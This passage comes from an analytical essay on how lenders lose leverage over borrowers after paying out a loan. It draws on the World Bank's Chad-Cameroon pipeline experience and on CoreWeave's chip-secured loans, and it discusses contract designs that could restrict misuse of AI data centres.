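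| Stage | What the lender can do | What limits its power |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Refuse to lend, or insist on a restriction | Rival lenders |
| Signed, nothing paid out | Withhold everything until the borrower meets the agreed conditions | It must pay once the borrower meets them |
| Partly paid out | Withhold the rest after a breach | An unfinished project may never repay what the lender has already put in |
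| Fully paid out | Demand reports, inspect and object to breaches | It has nothing left to withhold |
| Default | Accelerate the loan and seize property pledged as security | The borrower may refinance, or the security may be worth less than the debt |
| Prepaid | Usually nothing | The covenants have ended |

Suppose a borrower breaks a usage restriction after its lender has paid out $200 million of a $1 billion loan. The lender can withhold the other $800 million. If another bank would lend that sum at an interest rate two percentage points higher, the borrower would pay only $16 million more a year. But banks are wary of a half-built project that its first lender has just abandoned, so the borrower may be unable to replace the money at any interest rate. It could then be left with a building that has no chips and earns nothing.

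Once the lender has paid out the $1 billion, its main threat is acceleration, or demanding immediate repayment. By then the borrower may have a working project with paying customers, which is much easier to refinance than an unfinished one. Acceleration costs the borrower about $20 million a year if a new loan's interest rate is two percentage points higher, but the threat gives the lender no leverage if a rival matches the original terms.

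The threat also shrinks as the borrower repays. If the borrower repays $200 million at the end of each year for five years, refinancing at the start would cost it $20 million in extra interest in the first year, $16 million in the second and $60 million in all. Under the deterrence condition, that would deter misuse worth $50 million if the borrower is almost certain to be caught. A year later, only $40 million of the extra interest remains, so even certain acceleration would not deter the same misuse.

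### When calling in the loan hurts the lender

Acceleration is a much more serious threat to a borrower that cannot refinance, but the lender may not want to carry it out. The project company can't repay $1 billion at once because it has spent the money on the project, so the lender would have to seize the project or sell its parts.

Chips are poor security for this purpose. If a data centre's chips cost $1 billion and lose 30% of their resale value each year, they will fetch $490 million after two years. On the repayment schedule above, the borrower will still owe $600 million. The lender would lose $110 million plus its costs if it seized and sold the chips. If it ignored the misuse, it would probably be repaid in full, since a customer that uses chips for illegal surveillance may still pay its bills on time.

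The project's owners would lose their investment, but often nothing more unless they had guaranteed the loan. A government borrower may risk even less, because creditors can rarely seize state property. Large loans also come from groups of banks, so a bank that cares about the misuse may have to persuade others that care only about repayment.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar loss of power in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, so governments offer it generous terms. Once it has built a mine, which it cannot move, the government can raise its taxes or seize the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) adds that governments are more likely to demand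 new terms if the investment is more profitable than expected, or if local companies have learned to do the same work.

A lender's position is similar to the mining company's, except that the borrower already has the money and can stop obeying the conditions without seizing anything. *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux* applies Vernon's idea to private power stations in developing countries, where investment grew sharply during the 1990s and then collapsed.

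However, many such bargains have lasted. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances in Chile and abroad. Anaconda, which had no allies in Chile, received nothing. Mexico's government had the most power over foreign carmakers when they first wanted to enter the market. Eden and colleagues report that the carmakers gained power later because local businesses depended on them and the government wanted the new technology they promised.

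These companies kept their power by continuing to provide something the country could not easily get elsewhere. Lenders find this harder, because a borrower will value a lender's next loan only if it is larger or cheaper than what others would offer.

### The Chad-Cameroon pipeline

In the 1990s the World Bank had unusually strong leverage over Chad, one of the poorest countries in the world. Chad had oil but no coast, and the only workable export route was a pipeline of about 1,070 km through Cameroon. A group of oil companies led by Exxon was ready to build it. But the companies and their banks would go ahead only if a development bank joined them as a partner, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009).

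The Bank's influence was therefore much greater than its share of the money. The Bank and the International Finance Corporation (IFC), its arm for lending to companies, together provided about $338 million, or 9% of the expected $3.7 billion cost. Chad's government borrowed $37.2 million of this to buy shares in the companies that would own the pipeline, and another $41.2 million to learn to manage its oil industry and revenue.

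The Bank wanted Chad to spend the oil money on reducing poverty. In 1999, the year before the Bank approved the loans, Chad passed a law that divided up its future royalties and dividends. Of the royalties, 10% would go to a fund for future generations, 72% to priorities such as health, education and roads, 4.5% to the region that produced the oil, and the remaining 13.5% to the general budget. The oil companies would pay the money into an account in London, and the Bank could block withdrawals from it.

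The first sign of trouble came in August 2000, soon after the Bank approved the loans. Chad spent a large part of a $25 million bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. The government said it had arranged the purchase beforehand and that the agreement did not cover the bonus. Both claims were true, but the Bank considered the spending contrary to the spirit of the deal.

Chad's oil revenue began to arrive in late 2003, earlier than planned, and rising oil prices made it much larger than expected. The government's annual revenue grew from about $112 million in 2000 to more than $2 billion in 2008, almost 90% of it from oil. Chad now received far more from oil than from all foreign aid.

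In 2005, Chad's government pressed the Bank to relax the law. The Bank refused, but Chad changed the law anyway on 29 December. It abolished the fund for future generations, used the $36 million in it to reduce the budget deficit, and added security to the list of priorities. GlobalMarkets' *World Bank suspends Chad loans* reports that the Bank's president, Paul Wolfowitz, suspended all loans to Chad a week later. The Bank also froze withdrawals from the London account.

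The pipeline was already finished, so suspending loans could not stop the oil. Freezing the account threatened Chad more seriously because the account held the country's own income. But for a time the oil companies stopped paying into it at the government's request, after the Bank and another lender had given them permission. There were unconfirmed reports that Chad had threatened to nationalise the oil business. One person told the evaluators that the controls on the oil revenue had turned out to be very weak.

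The two sides reached an interim agreement within months and a fuller one in July 2006. The Bank accepted the end of the fund and resumed lending, while Chad promised to spend 70% of its whole budget on the priority sectors, which no longer included security. In 2007 Chad spent about 58% on them, mainly because military spending had risen sharply.

The Bank then decided to leave. It asked Chad about repaying early, indirectly in March 2008 and directly in August. On 5 September, Chad repaid the remaining $65.7 million, less than two weeks of its government's revenue that year. In a statement reproduced by Climate Diplomacy, a website about environmental conflicts, the Bank said the arrangements behind its involvement "were not working".

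The Bank asked for the prepayment, although it is often described as Chad's escape from the Bank's conditions. Chad had already escaped most of those conditions while it was still in debt. The prepayment ended the Bank's remaining contractual rights and protected its reputation. Some critics thought the Bank had given up its "seat at the table" just when Chad was earning the most, and some local organisations felt they had lost their only way of being heard.

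The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group blames the failure mainly on the government's lack of commitment, and doubts that any other design would have worked without it. The government blames rebel attacks and the conflict in neighbouring Darfur. Both explanations are plausible, but a lender needs leverage most when the borrower's commitment is weak or its priorities change, and by then the Bank had little.

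The Bank's conditions still had some effect. The evaluators think Chad probably spent more on the priority sectors than it would have without the Bank, and Chad did pay the oil region its share. Social and environmental protection was satisfactory during the pipeline's construction. Social problems emerged afterwards, which fits the idea that the Bank's power declined, although drilling had also spread beyond the original oil fields. The evaluators think that without the Bank, the oil companies would still have built the pipeline, but a year or two later and with weaker protections.

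### Complaints after the money has gone

People harmed by a project may not discover the damage until the lender has paid out the loan. Many development banks have a complaint body that can investigate whether the bank followed its own rules. This body can embarrass the bank and recommend changes, but it cannot order a government or company to compensate anyone.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel investigated three related projects in Chad while the pipeline was still under construction. The Panel found that the Bank's managers had followed several of the relevant environmental and social policies (*Chad-Cameroon Pipeline Project*, 2002). The Bank's board approved steps that the managers proposed in response. At that point, the Bank was still an important partner in the project and could expect the government and the companies to listen.

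The Panel's rules long reflected this loss of leverage. Until 2020, it could not accept a complaint after the Bank had paid out at least 95% of a loan. It can now accept complaints for up to 15 months after a project closes. The later deadline helps people who discover harm late, but it does not give the Bank new money to withhold.

In 2011, three years after Chad repaid the Bank, communities near the Chadian part of the pipeline complained to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about IFC. They could because IFC had lent to the oil companies and continued to monitor the pipeline after the Bank left. The ombudsman's *Compliance Appraisal* records that the complaint first went through dispute resolution. A lender that stays involved can therefore bring the two sides of a dispute together long after construction, even if it can no longer stop the project.

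### Loans secured on AI chips

Lenders to AI data centres have more ways to protect themselves than the World Bank had in Chad. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, arranged loans of $8.5 billion in March 2026, $3.1 billion in May and $2.6 billion in August. The March loan was the first secured on AI chips to get an investment-grade rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that advised on it.

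For the May loan, CoreWeave set up a separate company to own the chips and borrow the money. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) lists the conditions for each payout. The borrower must be insured, must not be in default and must have spent earlier payouts as agreed. Its customer contracts and data centre leases must be free of serious defaults. After the first payout, the borrower must also show purchase orders for the next batch of equipment.

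The lenders could withhold money for only about the first four and a half months of a loan that lasts five and a half years. Under the terms in CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the borrower could draw money until September 2026, but the loan runs until November 2031.

The lenders have since had to rely on other protections, including control over cash. Customers pay into accounts over which the lenders have security. The borrower's income must be at least 1.35 times its debt payments, so if it has $100 million in payments due, it needs to earn $135 million. If the borrower does badly, the lenders can stop it from passing money to CoreWeave.

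The lenders also have security over the chips and over all the shares in the borrower, and CoreWeave guarantees the loan. The shares may be worth more to them than the chips, because taking the shares could give them a working business instead of just used equipment. To keep the chips running, they would need the data centre buildings, which other companies may own. The agreement therefore requires the borrower to try to obtain letters giving the lenders step-in rights, which let a lender or its nominee take the borrower's place in a contract.

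If the lenders took over in this way, they would gain operational control and could decide who used the chips. They could cut off a customer that was using the chips for unlawful surveillance. But they would have taken over to recover their money, and most of it might come from that customer.

The May agreement also charges the borrower for repaying early during the first three years. In the first year, the borrower must pay a "make-whole" charge, which normally compensates lenders for lost interest. The charge is 2% of the repaid sum in the second year and 1% in the third, or $62 million and $31 million on the full $3.1 billion. The borrower also owes the charge if the lenders accelerate the loan after a default, which makes acceleration a stronger threat. From May 2029, two and a half years before the loan ends, the borrower can repay early without a charge.

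### Whether the loans restrict use

The lenders' protections mainly concern repayment. The agreement's covenants require the borrower to obey the law, comply with sanctions and anti-corruption rules, and stay in roughly the same business. Neither the covenants nor the conditions for paying out the loan ban surveillance, weapons work or any other lawful use of computing power. The published copy has some details removed by CoreWeave and does not include CoreWeave's customer contracts, which may contain their own usage restrictions.

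Under the agreement, the borrower breaks its promise to obey the law only if the violation could reasonably be expected to cause a "Material Adverse Effect", which broadly means serious harm to the business or the lenders' rights. If a customer illegally searched phone records, the lenders might have no grounds to act unless the scandal or a prosecution threatened the borrower's finances.

The lenders also learn little about how customers use the chips. Within 60 days of each payment, they get the serial numbers of the racks that hold the chips. They also get monthly reports on construction and quarterly reports on operations, and their representatives can visit the sites and inspect the accounts. This information could help them notice missing chips, perhaps sooner than the chipmaker would, but it would not tell them what the customers were doing.

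The agreement gives the lenders some say over who the customers are. The borrower may sell computing services only under the agreed customer contracts, and it needs the lenders' consent for some changes. But for one of these contracts, the agreement treats the lenders as having consented if the borrower proposes a replacement customer at least as creditworthy as the original, even one with a poor human rights record.

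The loan can even discourage CoreWeave from enforcing its own usage restrictions. If one of the main customer contracts is suspended for any reason, the borrower has 90 days to replace it with a similar one before the suspension becomes a default. Cancelling the contract can be an immediate default. CoreWeave could probably still switch off one service for one group of users, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200, without suspending the whole contract. But if it wanted to drop a large customer over misuse, it would have to consider whether its lenders might call in a loan of up to $3.1 billion.

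The August loan gives CoreWeave more room to change customers. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) says the loan lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average about three. When those contracts end, CoreWeave can renew them or rent the chips to someone else, subject to criteria in the loan agreement. Lenders that approve of the first customers could therefore end up financing very different ones for roughly the last two years.

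Commercial lenders have little reason to ban lawful uses of the chips that secure their loans. They are paid to judge whether a borrower will repay, and a ban would shrink the market for those chips. Public lenders have more reason to care about use. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which offers federal loans, guarantees and other support to groups of companies selling American AI systems abroad. The order requires their proposals to comply with export controls, outbound investment rules and US policies on end users. These rules mostly concern legality and who the customers are, though an agency could add limits on use to an individual loan.

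The US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign buyers pay for American goods, offers a precedent. By law, it generally cannot finance defence articles, but it may make an exception for non-lethal items that will be used mainly for civilian purposes, and it must then monitor how the buyer uses them. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office found that the bank had not received some of the required documents on time. A similar condition on chips for a foreign ministry would be much harder to check, because an inspector can't see what a processor is calculating in the way they can see an army driving a bulldozer.

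### Ways to keep leverage

A lender that wants to influence a project after completion could hold back part of the loan. In the $1 billion example, it might keep the last $100 million until the data centre had operated for a year without a breach. Withholding the money would be a weak threat if the borrower could get the same sum elsewhere for an extra $2 million a year. The threat would be stronger if the money were for an expansion that needed the lender's help. A borrower planning to misuse the chips could still comply until it received the last payment.

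Guarantees can preserve leverage after a loan is paid out. Acharya, Parlatore and Sundaresan (2024) model infrastructure projects in which a government might seize profits from the company running them. In their model, the best contracts often include a government guarantee to pay investors if the project fails, which gives the government a reason not to ruin it. This protects investors' money but may not protect the public against misuse. For example, a government that guaranteed a surveillance centre's debts would have a financial reason to keep the centre in use.

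A lender could ask the borrower for a guarantee tied to use, such as a $60 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) that the lender could draw on if an independent auditor confirmed a forbidden use. That would deter misuse worth $50 million if the chance of being caught and having to pay were at least about 83%. Refinancing the loan would not reduce the payment if the letter of credit remained in force. But the borrower would have to pay fees for the letter and let the auditor see how customers used the chips. A court might also refuse to enforce the payment if it looked like a penalty.

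Repeat lending seems promising for AI because data centre owners have to keep borrowing to replace their chips. A lender that expected to finance each new generation of chips could refuse the next loan after a breach. CoreWeave, for example, arranged $14.2 billion in its three loans within about five months. However, investors wanted to lend more than CoreWeave asked for in both March and August, so it could easily have replaced one disapproving bank.

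Lenders would therefore have to act together. The evaluators of the Chad project recommended that, in similar future projects, the major donors agree in advance that certain breaches will affect all their aid to a government. Export credit agencies could make a similar agreement about data centres. Commercial banks would find this harder because they compete for the business and might break competition law by jointly refusing to lend. Even a united group of Western lenders would have little power over a government with enough oil money of its own.

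A lender's remaining option is to make some duties survive prepayment. The covenants in CoreWeave's May agreement last only until "Payment in Full", so a usage restriction added to them would end with the debt. The lender could instead put the restriction in a separate contract that lasted, say, seven years, regardless of who financed the chips by then. That contract could give the lender a continuing right to audit, and it could require anyone who bought the chips to accept the same terms.

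This would remove the easiest way out, but the lender would have as much trouble proving a breach and a loss as a software supplier whose customer has its own copy. The letter of credit could back an agreed payment for each breach. The lender would also need a reason to keep paying auditors after its loan ended. A public lender might have one, but a commercial bank probably would not, so the contract should let someone else enforce the restriction, such as a regulator or the people it is meant to protect.
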